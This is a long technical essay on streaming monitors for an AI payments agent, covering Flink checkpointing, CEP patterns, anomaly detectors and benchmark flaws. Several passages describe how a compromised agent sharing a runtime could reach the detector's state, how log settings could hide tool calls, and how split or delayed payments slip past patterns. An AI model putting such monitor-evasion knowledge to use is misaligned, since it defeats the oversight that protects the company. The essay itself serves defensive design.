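By default, checkpointing is off and Flink keeps saved state in the memory of its coordinating process, so an operator has to turn checkpointing on and choose durable storage. Frequent checkpoints shorten recovery because Flink has fewer events to reread, but the Apache Flink project warns that they can use a lot of resources when a program has terabytes of state. Engineers can also trigger a savepoint, a checkpoint that doesn't expire, before installing a new version of the detector.

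### Trying a new rule on past traffic

The company can replay past payments from Kafka to tune a rule before relying on it. It might compare thresholds of three and four new payees in ten minutes, and count how many of last month's legitimate payments each would have flagged. Because Flink can group events by event time, it can process weeks of them in seconds and still place each one in the right window.

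Replays are less reliable when the program looks up data in outside systems. LeMagIT's *RAG, A2A, détection d'anomalies* quotes Confluent's documentation, which warns that a replay can overload those systems and may retrieve today's data instead of the data from that time. When replaying the packaging payment, the program might check the supplier database, find that the account ending 4471 has been on file for a month, and treat it as familiar. To avoid this, the company can store the result of each lookup in the original event.

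Past traffic also cannot show how the agent would have responded to the rule. If a gate had held the packaging payment, the agent might have retried it, split it into smaller amounts or moved on to the next invoice, and the later events would have been different. A replay therefore gives a good estimate of how many payments a rule would flag, but a less reliable estimate of how much money it would save.

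### When the monitor falls behind

Robinhood's almost 30 million tool uses a day average about 350 a second. If a monitor receives events at this rate but can process only 300 a second, its internal buffers fill and the slow step forces earlier steps to wait, which engineers call back-pressure. Eventually Flink reads more slowly from Kafka, where unread events pile up in a backlog called consumer lag. After ten minutes, the backlog is 30,000 events, and a new event waits 100 seconds for its score. If traffic then drops to 250 a second, the monitor needs another ten minutes to catch up.

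Average load can hide an overloaded task when most events share a key. The agent that made four-fifths of the payments in Srivastava and Paul's data would overload one Flink task, just as it would one Kafka partition. A programmer can divide this agent's events among eight temporary keys, compute eight partial totals and add them. Each task then handles about a tenth of the traffic. This works for sums and counts, but not for rules that depend on the order of events, such as a change of bank details followed by a payment.

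State can also grow until the program slows down or runs out of memory. Flink removes time-based windows when they expire, but a list of known accounts grows with every new supplier. If each agent run gets its own key, state from finished runs accumulates too. Programmers normally set a time limit after which Flink deletes unused state. The limit affects detection, because a supplier that bills once a year could look new every time if the limit is one year.

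Published latency figures are only a rough guide to these delays. Apache Flink's developers report that waiting for barriers usually adds "a few milliseconds" of latency, but can add hours in programs with a very slow path. They base these figures on experience and don't state the hardware, traffic or amount of state, so the figures aren't a benchmark. For comparison, Kafka's fullest acknowledgement takes around 10 milliseconds, and Confluent gives 200 milliseconds as Flink's default interval between watermarks. In a healthy system, a five-second allowance for late events is longer than all of these. An operator should measure the time from payment request to score on its own traffic, and look at the slowest 1% as well as the average.

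### Attacks on the pipeline

An attacker may not need to deceive the monitor if they can disable it. In November 2026, Oracle and the OpenJDK project fixed Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java software on which both Kafka and Flink run. Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026) reports that the flaw is in code that decodes Base64, a common way to represent files as text, and that a string of 64 As and an equals sign can trigger it. Only processors with certain instructions are vulnerable. Taking over a machine is difficult, but crashing the Java process is easy, and repeated requests can keep a service down. There was no evidence of successful attacks at the time.

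Apache Flink (2026) told users to upgrade Java, or to switch off the affected code until they could, because Flink itself needed no change. The flaw is a problem for a payment monitor because invoices come from strangers, and a malicious attachment could crash a detector that decoded it on a vulnerable machine. Flink would then restart the detector from the last checkpoint and read the same event again, so a single invoice could keep the detector down until an engineer removed the event or updated Java. Whether payments continue in the meantime depends on how the company has set its gate.

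People with legitimate access can also be a threat. In May 2026, Visser disclosed a critical flaw, *CVE-2026-35194*, that let anyone with permission to submit Flink queries run their own code on the machines that process events. An analyst who was only supposed to read payment statistics could have altered the detector's totals. Upgrading Flink fixes this flaw, and the company can limit the damage from future flaws by giving analysts a separate cluster with a copy of the data.

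### Running the agent inside Flink

Flink can also run the agents themselves. *FLIP 531 Initiate Flink Agents as a new Sub Project*, the founding proposal by Falconer, Meyers and Song, describes agents that respond to business events without waiting for a person's prompt, and lists "No human gating" among the features of the intended uses. Each agent is a step in the stream, so an approved invoice could enter and a payment request could leave. Version 0.4.0 of Flink Agents came out in October 2026, and Apache Flink calls it the final planned step towards a production-ready 1.0.

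For payments, the software's main attraction is its ability to recover after a crash. Song (2026), in *Apache Flink Agents 0.2.0 Release Announcement*, says that it saves the results of completed steps, so a restarted agent does not repeat a payment it has already recorded. Song also claims exactly-once consistency for the outside effects of tool calls, but saved results alone can't ensure this, because the agent may crash after the bank has paid but before the result is saved. Since version 0.3, programmers can supply code that checks such unfinished actions after a crash. For the packaging payment, this code could look up the payment at the bank by its idempotency key, 52-3308-1. Without the key or some other way to identify the payment, the code couldn't determine whether the bank had paid.

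The monitor may be an agent too. Xie (2026), in *Apache Flink Agents 0.3.0 Release Announcement*, suggests using Flink Agents for risk control, where an agent approves, blocks or challenges each transaction within seconds. A company could therefore run its accounts-payable agent and the agent that checks it in the same Flink program. The monitor would receive every recorded action directly, and a crash would stop both the payments and the monitoring.

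But sharing a runtime makes the monitor much less independent. Flink normally runs several tasks in one Java process, so a flaw that let the payment agent run its own code could also give it access to the detector's state. A slow call to a language model can create back-pressure that delays scoring other payments. The event log also comes from the program being monitored. Version 0.3 lets operators set the log's level of detail for each type of event, so a careless setting could drop the tool calls a detector needs.

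The company can keep the recovery features and still separate the monitor from the agent. The monitor can run on its own cluster, under different administrators, and read the proxy's log of payment requests instead of the agent's log. If only the proxy holds the bank credential, an agent that takes over its Flink cluster still has to send payments through the proxy.

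## Matching suspicious sequences with complex event processing

Three quick payments to a supplier's new bank account are probably harmless if a clerk approved the change of account, but alarming if nobody did. A running count can't distinguish the two cases, so the detector has to match a sequence of events, including a missing approval. Complex event processing (CEP) does this, and Flink's library for it is FlinkCEP. Ververica's *Complex Event Processing with Flink* compares CEP to running live data through a stored query, the reverse of an ordinary database search. Waehner, in *Complex Event Processing (CEP) with Apache Flink*, recommends CEP for sequences of events over time, and ordinary stream processing for filters, totals and joins.

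### From a pattern to a state machine

The method grew out of research on radio tags. *High-Performance Complex Event Processing over Streams* (Wu, Diao and Rizvi, 2006) describes a system that matches patterns in streams of tag readings. One of its uses was detecting shoplifting, where an item is read at a shelf and later at the exit, but not at the checkout in between. The bank-account rule has the same structure, with the approval in place of the checkout.

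In *Efficient Pattern Matching over Event Streams*, Agrawal, Diao and colleagues (2008) showed how to compile such a pattern into a state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events meet certain conditions. Each step of the pattern becomes a state. When an event arrives, the program can store it and move to the next state, or ignore it and stay in the current one. The events stored so far form a partial match. If an event satisfies two conditions, the program copies the partial match and follows both routes. A match is complete when it reaches the final state.

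Till (2016), a Flink developer, told a user that FlinkCEP mainly follows this paper. It creates one state for each entry in the pattern and adds a loop to skip irrelevant events where the pattern allows them.

### FlinkCEP's operators

In Apache Flink's *FlinkCEP*, a condition is the test that an event must pass at each step. A simple condition uses only the event itself, such as whether the amount exceeds $500. An iterative condition can also use events already in the partial match, so it can check whether a payment went to the account named in an earlier change. Quantifiers set how many events a step accepts: `times(3)` requires three, `oneOrMore` has no upper limit, and `optional` lets the step be absent.

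Contiguity determines which events may come between two steps of a pattern. Suppose the pattern is a change of bank details followed by a payment, and the stream contains a change, a lookup of the supplier's record, payment 1 and payment 2.

| Contiguity | Operator | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | `next` | None |
| Relaxed | `followedBy` | Change and payment 1 |
| Non-deterministic relaxed | `followedByAny` | Change and payment 1; change and payment 2 |

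Under strict contiguity, a lookup that occurs before the payment ends the partial match. Because agents look things up constantly, a strict pattern over all of an agent's events would miss most real cases. Relaxed contiguity skips the lookup and matches the first payment that fits. The non-deterministic form also keeps the partial match open after that payment, so a later payment can produce another match.

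`within` sets the longest time allowed between the first and last events of a match, and FlinkCEP discards partial matches that exceed it. A programmer can have these expired partial matches reported separately, which would reveal cases such as an unapproved change followed by two payments instead of three. `notFollowedBy` discards a partial match if a forbidden event occurs between the steps before and after it in the pattern.

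Skip strategies limit overlapping matches. If the pattern is a change followed by one or more payments, three payments after a change produce three matches, one with the first payment, one with the first two and one with all three. `SKIP_TO_NEXT` keeps only the first match, so a clerk gets one alert for each change.

A skip strategy can also delay an alert. According to the Apache Flink bug report *Early-started partial match timeout not yield completed matches*, FlinkCEP holds back a completed match while an earlier partial match is still open. In the reported case, it produced no output even after the partial match had expired. An attacker who changed a supplier's details twice might therefore use the first change to delay the alert about the second. A company that uses a skip strategy should test this case on its version of Flink, or accept every match and remove duplicate alerts afterwards.

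### An unapproved change and three payments

The accounts-payable company wants an alert when a supplier's bank details change, no approval follows, and three payments go to the new account, all within ten minutes. In outline, the FlinkCEP pattern is:

```
begin("change")            bank details change
notFollowedBy("approval")  someone approves the change
followedBy("payment")      a payment goes to the new account
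  times(3)
within(10 minutes)
```

Flink divides the stream by supplier number, so events about one supplier can't complete a pattern that began with another supplier. The stream must include events from the supplier database as well as payment requests. In this invented case, the agent pays supplier 87, a cleaning company.

| Event time | Event | Partial match afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | Bank account changes to one ending 9026 | Change |
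| 14:03:10 | $390 payment to 9026 | Change, payment 1 |
| 14:04:00 | Agent looks up the supplier's record | Change, payment 1 |
| 14:05:30 | $410 payment to 9026 | Change, payments 1 and 2 |
| 14:07:45 | $430 payment to 9026 | Complete: change, payments 1, 2 and 3 |

An approval at 14:02:40 would have discarded the partial match, so the payments would have raised no alert. An approval at 14:04:30 would have been too late, because `notFollowedBy` covers only the gap between the change and the first payment. The company may want this, since the first payment went out without approval. If an approval at any time before the third payment should cancel the alert, the programmer has to write the payments as separate steps and put a `notFollowedBy` before each one.

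The pattern also assumes that approval comes after the change. If a clerk approves the new details before anyone enters them, every legitimate change would look unapproved, so the program would have to check for an earlier approval instead.

### The same rule in SQL

Analysts who don't write Java can express sequences with `MATCH_RECOGNIZE`, a clause added to the SQL standard in 2016. Flink translates the clause into a FlinkCEP pattern. The query below assumes a table that contains only changes, approvals and payments, each with its supplier and account.

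```sql
SELECT *
FROM AccountEvents
MATCH_RECOGNIZE (
  PARTITION BY supplier, account
  ORDER BY event_time
  MEASURES
    C.event_time AS changed_at,
    P3.event_time AS third_payment_at
  ONE ROW PER MATCH
  AFTER MATCH SKIP PAST LAST ROW
  PATTERN (C P1 P2 P3) WITHIN INTERVAL '10' MINUTE
  DEFINE
    C  AS kind = 'change',
    P1 AS kind = 'payment',
    P2 AS kind = 'payment',
    P3 AS kind = 'payment'
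)
```

`DEFINE` sets the conditions, `PATTERN` sets their order, and `MEASURES` sets the output. Apache Flink's *Pattern Recognition* explains that steps written side by side in `PATTERN` are strictly contiguous. An approval anywhere between the change and the third payment therefore breaks the match, even though the query never mentions approvals. This works only because the table leaves out lookups and other irrelevant events, which would also break the match.

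Flink supports only part of the standard. It returns one summary row per match and can't list every event in the match, so the analyst has to specify in `MEASURES` every value the clerk will need. `WITHIN`, which is Flink's own addition, is important here because the general time limit that operators set for unused state does not apply to `MATCH_RECOGNIZE`.

### Waiting for the watermark

When FlinkCEP uses event time, it buffers events in timestamp order and processes each one only after a watermark has passed it. With the five-second allowance for late events and one signal a second from the proxy, the third payment, made at 14:07:45, completes the match at about 14:07:51.

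FlinkCEP, like Flink's windows, leaves out events that arrive after the watermark has passed their timestamps. If one of the payments arrives late, the detector counts only two and misses the case. If the approvals system loses its connection and the 14:02:40 approval arrives a minute late, the detector raises a false alert about an approved change. The programmer can send late events to a side output, where another program can look for a late approval and withdraw the alert.

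A pattern can avoid the wait by using processing time instead. But changes and approvals come from the supplier database and payments come from the proxy, so a brief delay in either source could reverse the order of events.

### When a match can hold a payment

The bank-account pattern ends with a payment, so the proxy can hold that payment if it records the request before calling the bank and then waits for the detector. In the example, the proxy would hold the $430 payment, but the first two payments, worth $800, would already have gone through. To stop all three, the company could shorten the pattern to one payment after an unapproved change, but the proxy would then also hold legitimate payments whenever a clerk was slow to record an approval.

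FlinkCEP produces output when a pattern matches, so the proxy gets no reply for a harmless payment. The proxy therefore has to wait until the watermark has passed the payment's event time, which takes about six seconds in this example. That delay is small for a supplier invoice but long for a trading order. The proxy also needs separate confirmation that the detector is running, because a crashed detector produces no matches either.

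A pattern that ends with a missing event can't hold the payment that preceded it, because it matches only after the time allowed for the missing event has passed. Ma's *Support Pattern end with notFollowedBy with window* gives the example of a customer who creates an order and doesn't pay within ten minutes. The partial match stays pending until the ten minutes have passed. Software AG's *Specifying 'and not' logic to detect when events are missing* describes a similar rule, in another product, that raises an alert if an order has not shipped after an hour.

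For supplier 87, the rule "no approval within ten minutes of a change" would match shortly after 14:12, more than four minutes after the third payment. The alert would come too late to stop the payments already made, but a gate could use it to hold any later payment to the account.

### When partial matches multiply

The packaging payment from the earlier example would not match the bank-account pattern, because it was a single payment two days after the change. An attacker can also avoid the pattern by waiting eleven minutes after the change. The company could extend `within` to three days and use an iterative condition to require that the three payments fall within ten minutes of each other.

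With `followedBy`, this longer pattern can miss an attack. If the attacker sends one small test payment on the first day and three larger ones on the second, FlinkCEP takes the test payment as the first of the three. The later payments then fall outside the ten-minute window, and the pattern doesn't match. With `followedByAny`, FlinkCEP also tries each later payment as the first, so it finds the three on the second day.

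Trying more combinations takes more memory and time. In an example from FlinkCEP's documentation, a pattern consists of an opening event, one or more "b" events, and a closing event. If the stream contains three b's, relaxed contiguity within the series gives six matches and the non-deterministic form gives seven. With 20 b's, the numbers are 210 and 1,048,575, because the non-deterministic form tries every possible selection of b's. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the number of partial matches grows at most polynomially with the number of events in the time window, unless the pattern may skip relevant events, in which case it can grow exponentially.

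Even the form of skipping that takes less computation can slow matching considerably. Agrawal and colleagues ran patterns on simulated share prices and measured how many events their program processed per second. For a pattern that required a strictly rising price, letting the program skip events that didn't fit cut the speed by a factor of about ten. With skipping, the program kept an average of two partial matches open at each step, compared with 0.01 without it. Merging partial matches that would develop identically from then on made this pattern about 1.4 times as fast. The patterns that took the most computation then ran at over 10,000 events a second on an ordinary computer of the time, far more than the accounts-payable agent produces.

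Dawid (2019), replying to a user on a Flink mailing list, explained that the time limit set by `within` clears old partial matches, so memory use should level off if events arrive at a steady rate. A longer window raises that level. A payment platform that handles 10,000 changes of bank details a day would have about 70 partial matches open with a ten-minute window and 30,000 with a three-day window, not counting any copies that payments create. The accounts-payable company might have half a dozen.

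Beginning a pattern with a rare event also helps. Changes of bank details are rare, so the pattern opens few partial matches. A pattern that began with a payment and required a later change would open a partial match for each of the agent's 200 daily payments.

### What patterns do well and what they miss

A match consists of specific events, so the clerk who receives the alert can see which change, which missing approval and which three payments caused it. An auditor can read the rule and judge whether it is reasonable. Replaying past events should also produce the same matches each time, except for differences caused by late events.

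Changing a running pattern takes more care. Alibaba Cloud's *Pattern recognition* warns that partial matches stored by the old state machine are incompatible with a modified one. If an engineer installed a new version at 14:06 without the old state, the detector would lose supplier 87's change and first two payments. Replaying events from at least one full window earlier would restore them, but the new version would have to suppress alerts the company had already received.

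The main weakness of patterns is that they match only sequences somebody has anticipated. An attacker can avoid the rule by sending two payments instead of three, or by registering a new supplier instead of changing an existing one. The company can write a pattern for each variant, but a language model agent may also make a harmful series of tool calls that nobody has imagined.

### Comparing events with the permitted process

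In streaming conformance checking, the company describes the permitted process instead of suspicious sequences, and the program reports any event that departs from it. Each event has an activity name and a case identifier, which groups the events that belong to one piece of work, such as a change to one supplier's details.

The simplest version stores a table of which activities may directly follow which. If payments aren't allowed directly after a change, the program reports supplier 87's first payment at 14:03:10, more than four minutes before the pattern is complete. But this version compares each event only with the one before it. If the agent had looked up the supplier's record between the change and the payment, the program would have reported nothing, because a lookup may follow a change and a payment may follow a lookup.

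A Petri net, a model in which activities produce and consume tokens, avoids this mistake. Approving a change of account produces a token, which the first payment to the new account must consume. If the agent pays without an approval, the program records a missing token, no matter how many lookups came between the change and the payment.

Another version checks timing. Suppose the company makes its first payment to a changed account five days after the change on average, with a standard deviation of one day. Supplier 87's first payment came after 70 seconds, about five standard deviations early. The packaging payment came after two days, three standard deviations early, so this check could flag it even though the bank-account pattern could not.

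Conformance checking can detect sequences that nobody listed as suspicious, but it also reports legitimate steps that the process model leaves out. A fixed payment program follows the same few routes every day, but an agent that chooses its own steps may add a harmless new one, such as asking a supplier for a corrected invoice. Each new step produces false alerts until someone adds it to the model. The checker also can't be sure when a case has ended, so it can't report a missing final step without a time limit.

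Both methods depend on the approval being genuine. If a fraudster persuades a clerk to approve the account ending 9026, the approval cancels the partial match and supplies the token. The payments then follow the permitted order, so only their timing, amounts or other details can reveal the fraud.

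## Anomaly detectors for transaction streams

Anomaly detectors score how unusual each event is compared with earlier ones, so nobody has to describe a fraud in advance.

Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a single value far from all the others, such as a $1,900 invoice when most are near $400. A contextual anomaly is ordinary in general but unusual in its setting. For example, a $600 payment is normal for the accounts-payable agent, but unusual if it goes to a cleaning company that has billed between $390 and $430 every month. A collective anomaly is a group of events that look normal one by one but are unusual together, such as 30 payments of about $400 to the same new supplier in an hour. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds anomalies that appear only when a detector considers several measurements together.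 For example, the agent may often pay $850 and often pay new accounts, but rarely pay $850 to a new account.

### Z-scores and moving baselines

The simplest detector measures how many standard deviations a payment lies from the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the amount, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. For the accounts-payable agent, a $1,900 payment has z = (1,900 − 400) / 150 = 10, so any sensible threshold would flag it. A $400 invoice overcharged by 10% has z = (440 − 400) / 150, or about 0.27, well within ordinary variation. The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of formula. If that supplier's own invoices average $400 with a standard deviation of $10, the same $440 invoice has z = 4.

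Baselines also have to follow changes in prices and suppliers. An exponentially weighted mean does this by giving recent payments more weight. After each payment x, the program updates the mean m and the variance v, using the old mean in both lines:

new m = m + α(x − m)

new v = (1 − α)(v + α(x − m)²)

The constant α sets how quickly the baseline adapts. With α = 0.01, a single $1,900 payment raises the mean from $400 to $415 and the standard deviation from $150 to $211. A second $1,900 payment then has a z-score of 7 instead of 10. Statisticians call this masking, because one anomaly helps hide the next. The program can avoid it by leaving flagged payments out of the baseline until a clerk clears them.

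Z-scores are also misleading when amounts are skewed, and invoice amounts usually have a long upper tail. If amounts were normally distributed, the agent would make a payment above $850 about once every four days. With a lognormal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation, about 1.2% of payments exceed $850, which is more than two a day. Taking the logarithm of each amount before computing the z-score corrects for this. On that scale, the $850 packaging invoice has a z-score of only 2.3, and the $1,900 payment has one of 4.5.

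### CUSUM for small, lasting errors

Suppose a software update makes the agent add 10% tax to invoices that already include it. No single payment looks wrong, but the agent now overpays by about $40 every time. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect this because it adds up small deviations:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the floor at zero stops a run of small payments from cancelling out a later increase. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects decreases. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. If every payment were $550, each would add 0.5 to C, and C would exceed h = 5 at the eleventh payment.

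The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations until an alarm. Here, each observation is one of the agent's payments. The last column covers the EWMA chart, a related method that compares an exponentially weighted mean with fixed limits. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest payment, the limits settle at about $147 above and below $400.

| Shift in mean | New mean payment | Alarm at 3 standard deviations | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA chart |
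|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (false alarm) | $400 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | $475 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | $550 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | $850 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for these averages, gives similar results for CUSUM, with 469 payments before a false alarm and 10.3 before it detects a shift of one standard deviation. At 200 payments a day, a false alarm every 465 payments means one every 2.3 days. Looking only for overpayments would roughly double that interval. These figures all assume that payments are independent and normally distributed, and that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation. Skewed invoice amounts would cause more false alarms.

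The tax error is a shift of 0.27 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's approximation gives an average of about 125 payments before the alarm, and by then the agent would have overpaid about $5,000. By the same formula, tuning the detector to the smaller shift, with k = 0.13 and h at about 12.5, would cut the average to about 75 payments with roughly the same rate of false alarms.

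CUSUM works here because the error affects every invoice. If one supplier out of hundreds adds 10% to its invoices, the agent's overall mean hardly moves. The company could keep a separate sum for each supplier, but if a supplier bills weekly, its sum would take about ten weeks to detect even a shift of one standard deviation.

A CUSUM alarm also gives an estimate of the new mean, μ + σk + σC/N, where N is the number of payments since the sum was last zero. In the $550 example, this is 400 + 75 + 150 × 5.5 / 11 = $550. A clerk can compare this estimate with recent invoices to look for the cause. After installing a new version of the agent, the company can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 payments to 6.4, but it also reduces the average time to a false alarm from 465 payments to 430.

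### Isolation forests and their streaming relatives

Z-scores and CUSUM track one number at a time, while an isolation forest can combine many, such as the amount, the hour and the age of the supplier's bank account. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced the method, which separates anomalies from other points directly instead of first building a profile of normal behaviour.

The program takes a random sample of past payments, often 256. It picks one feature at random, splits the sample at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting each part until every payment is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. It then builds perhaps 100 such trees from different samples. An unusual payment has few neighbours, so a few cuts are normally enough to isolate it. The score is:

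s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate payment x, n is the sample size, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. c(n) is the average number of cuts for a sample of size n, about 10.2 when n is 256. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and a payment that takes c(n) cuts on average scores 0.5. With n at 256, a payment that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

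Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that isolation forests are effective at finding points geometrically isolated from the rest. A forged invoice that closely imitates real ones has many near neighbours, so this property doesn't help detect it.

Irrelevant features can also make an isolation forest fail. In *Robust Random Cut Forest Based Anomaly Detection On Streams*, Guha, Mishra and colleagues (2016) created two clusters of 1,000 points and placed ten anomalous points between them. With two features, the forest separated the ten easily. With 30 features, of which only one distinguished the groups, the forest made most of its cuts on useless features. In ten trials, between 48 and 430 ordinary points scored at least as high as the most anomalous of the ten points between the clusters. A company that gives the detector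 every field in its payment log may therefore get worse results than one that chooses a few.

Guha and colleagues' random cut forest chooses which features to cut in proportion to their range, so it cuts more often along features where the data are spread out. It can add new payments to a tree and remove old ones without rebuilding it, which suits a stream. The score measures how much a new point changes the tree's description of the other points. Near-duplicates, such as five forged invoices, can hide one another, so the method also measures the effect of removing a whole group and divides it by the group's size.

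Choosing which feature to cut in proportion to its range makes the result depend on units. If amounts span $2,000 and hours span 24, almost 99% of the first cuts fall on the amount. Engineers therefore have to rescale the features, a step that an ordinary isolation forest doesn't require.

Half-space trees are simpler still. The program builds each tree before it has any data, by repeatedly choosing a feature at random and halving its range. It then counts how many recent payments fall in each region and treats payments in nearly empty regions as anomalies. *Fast Wireless Sensor Anomaly Detection based on Data Stream in Edge Computing* (2021) notes that the trees can follow a changing stream without rebuilding. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) warns that random halving divides the data too coarsely when there are many features.

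Operators don't have to write such detectors themselves. Confluent (2026) added a Flink function, initially in early access, that scores several measurements jointly. In its example, an otherwise normal card payment becomes suspicious only when it comes from a new device or an unrecognised location.

### Forecasts and sequence models

Forecasting models use the order of events. The program predicts the next value from recent ones and scores the squared difference between the prediction and the actual value. In the simplest version, autoregression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the last p values:

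ŷₜ = w₀ + w₁yₜ₋₁ + … + wₚyₜ₋ₚ

ARIMA, a widely used extension, also uses past prediction errors and can model the changes between values instead of the values. These models need regularly spaced data, so the company would use hourly totals instead of individual payments. Suppose a model predicts $10,000 for Friday at 3 p.m. and its errors have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the agent makes ten extra payments of $400 in that hour, the total is four standard deviations too high, although each payment looks normal. The forecast doesn't show which ten payments were extra.

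Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads events in order and keeps a summary of what came before. An autoencoder compresses a stretch of activity, such as the agent's last 20 payments, into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Engineers train it on normal activity and use the average reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Zhong and colleagues point out that autoencoders often reconstruct anomalies well too, which keeps the score low. A clerk can also learn little from a large error about what is wrong with a payment.

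The extra complexity of neural detectors may not help. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that plain autoregression consistently matched or outperformed recent neural detectors on standard benchmarks while using orders of magnitude less computation. Autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values, and they argue that this is the best prediction from a fixed number of past values if normal behaviour is a stationary Gaussian process. This is a statistical model for random signals whose properties don't change over time. Payment streams may not fit it, because a company's spending changes with its business.

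*Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) is more favourable to neural networks, finding that earlier tests underestimated them on one well-known dataset. Even on that dataset, a basic autoencoder and a small linear model were among the best performers, and each typically took about a second to train and run. A small company therefore has little reason to start with a large network.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

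Many published detector scores are too high, which makes these comparisons less reliable. The main cause is point adjustment, a scoring rule that gives a detector credit for an entire anomaly if it flags any part of it. Suppose the agent overpays 50 invoices between 10:00 and 12:00, and the detector flags only the one at 11:55. Its recall is 1 in 50, or 2%, but point adjustment raises it to 100%. The adjusted score would badly mislead an operator who wanted to stop the payments.

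Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The detector in the running example, with 17% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 28%. With point adjustment, even random scores can get a much higher F1. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, measured 89% for them on artificial data, reproducing a result Kim and colleagues published in 2022.

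Researchers have since introduced stricter measures, which Lyu tested on 250 data series. A random detector that ran once scored within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the series under any of the new measures. When Lyu ran random detectors 41 times and kept the best score, that score was within 10% on 98% of the series under one measure, affiliation-F1. It was also within 10% on at least 60% of the series under measures that use the ROC curve, which compares recall with the false-positive rate.

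Measures that use precision were much harder to inflate, and the figure for the two main ones was 8%. A detector that flags payments at random has a precision close to the base rate, which is 0.5% in the running example, and repeated attempts barely change that. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore ask for its precision and recall, and find out how many runs the developers made before reporting the result.

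The test data can be faulty too. *PaAno* (2026) notes that some benchmarks label normal values as anomalies, or assume that an anomaly occurs only once or at the end of a series. In *Dynamic Anomaly Identification in Accounting Transactions via Multi-Head Self-Attention Networks*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report an F1 of 86% for a neural network designed to find anomalies in accounting transactions. But they tested it on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, so the result provides no evidence about invoices. They also don't explain how they decided which emails were anomalous.

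### Unusual payments and harmful ones

An anomaly score measures how unusual a transaction is, not whether it is harmful. The $1,900 payment with a z-score of 10 may be an annual software licence that a manager approved. A forged invoice for $400, the mean amount, has a z-score of 0. If an agent has paid the wrong account every month for a year, those payments have become part of its baseline.

Supervised learning trains a model on past payments that people have labelled as good or bad. Fraud teams often use boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts payments through a series of tests, such as whether the amount exceeds $500 and whether the account is new. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and the combined output is an estimated probability of fraud. The model learns only about frauds that somebody has found and labelled, often weeks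 later, so it may miss new kinds. It also doesn't update with each payment, so engineers have to retrain it regularly.

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) compared four supervised models on about 1.3 million artificial card transactions, 0.58% of them fraudulent. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, found 75% of the fraud, but only 7% of its alerts were correct. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, found 95%, and 67% of its alerts were correct.

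### A simulated system for agent payments

Ogunsusi, who works in fraud risk at American Express, then used XGBoost in a system for agent payments called the Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System (ACAGS). Because no suitable public data existed, Ogunsusi assigned 1,422 simulated agents to the card data, gave them spending limits and permissions, and added 12,317 attacks of five kinds.

The study added features in groups and averaged the results over ten runs. With basic transaction details alone, F1 was 52.1%. Adding behavioural features, such as the difference from the customer's usual spending and the time since the last purchase, raised it to 67.5%. Adding features of the agent, such as its spending limit and a trust score, raised it to 69.5%. Most of the improvement came from the behavioural features, which use the same kind of history that card issuers already use. In an earlier test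 on the card data, XGBoost scored an F1 of 78.6%, and Ogunsusi doesn't explain why the later figures are lower.

ACAGS combines the fraud probability with fixed checks on the agent's identity and permissions, then approves, reviews or rejects each payment. As expected, it detected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope and every misuse of delegated authority, since the fixed checks test for exactly these violations. It detected 99.7% of attempts to impersonate an agent, but only 72.3% of payments by compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that an attacker has taken over. It automatically approved 27.3% of the compromised agents' payments.

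ACAGS approved 34.9% of all fraudulent test transactions, but these made up only 17% of the fraud by value. It rejected 1.03% of legitimate transactions or sent them to review, which would be about two a day for the accounts-payable company. The agents, the attacks and the underlying card purchases were artificial, and the attackers didn't adapt to the system. The results were stable across the ten runs of this simulation, but they can't show how ACAGS would perform with real agents.

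### Thirteen threats to a bank

In *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking*, Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026) tested several detectors on 13 kinds of fraud and money laundering. They simulated 90 days of activity in 3,470 accounts, with 237,669 transactions and 113,508 online sessions. Their combined system adds the weighted scores of three parts: an LSTM that follows each account's history, a set of thresholds for amounts and speed, and a module that examines how money moves between accounts. The table shows F1 scores for some of the threats.

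| Threat | Data | Rules | Isolation forest | LSTM | Combined |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online card fraud | Transactions | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Deposits split to avoid reporting | Transactions | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Payment redirection | Transactions | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Payment redirection | Sessions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Session hijacking | Sessions | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
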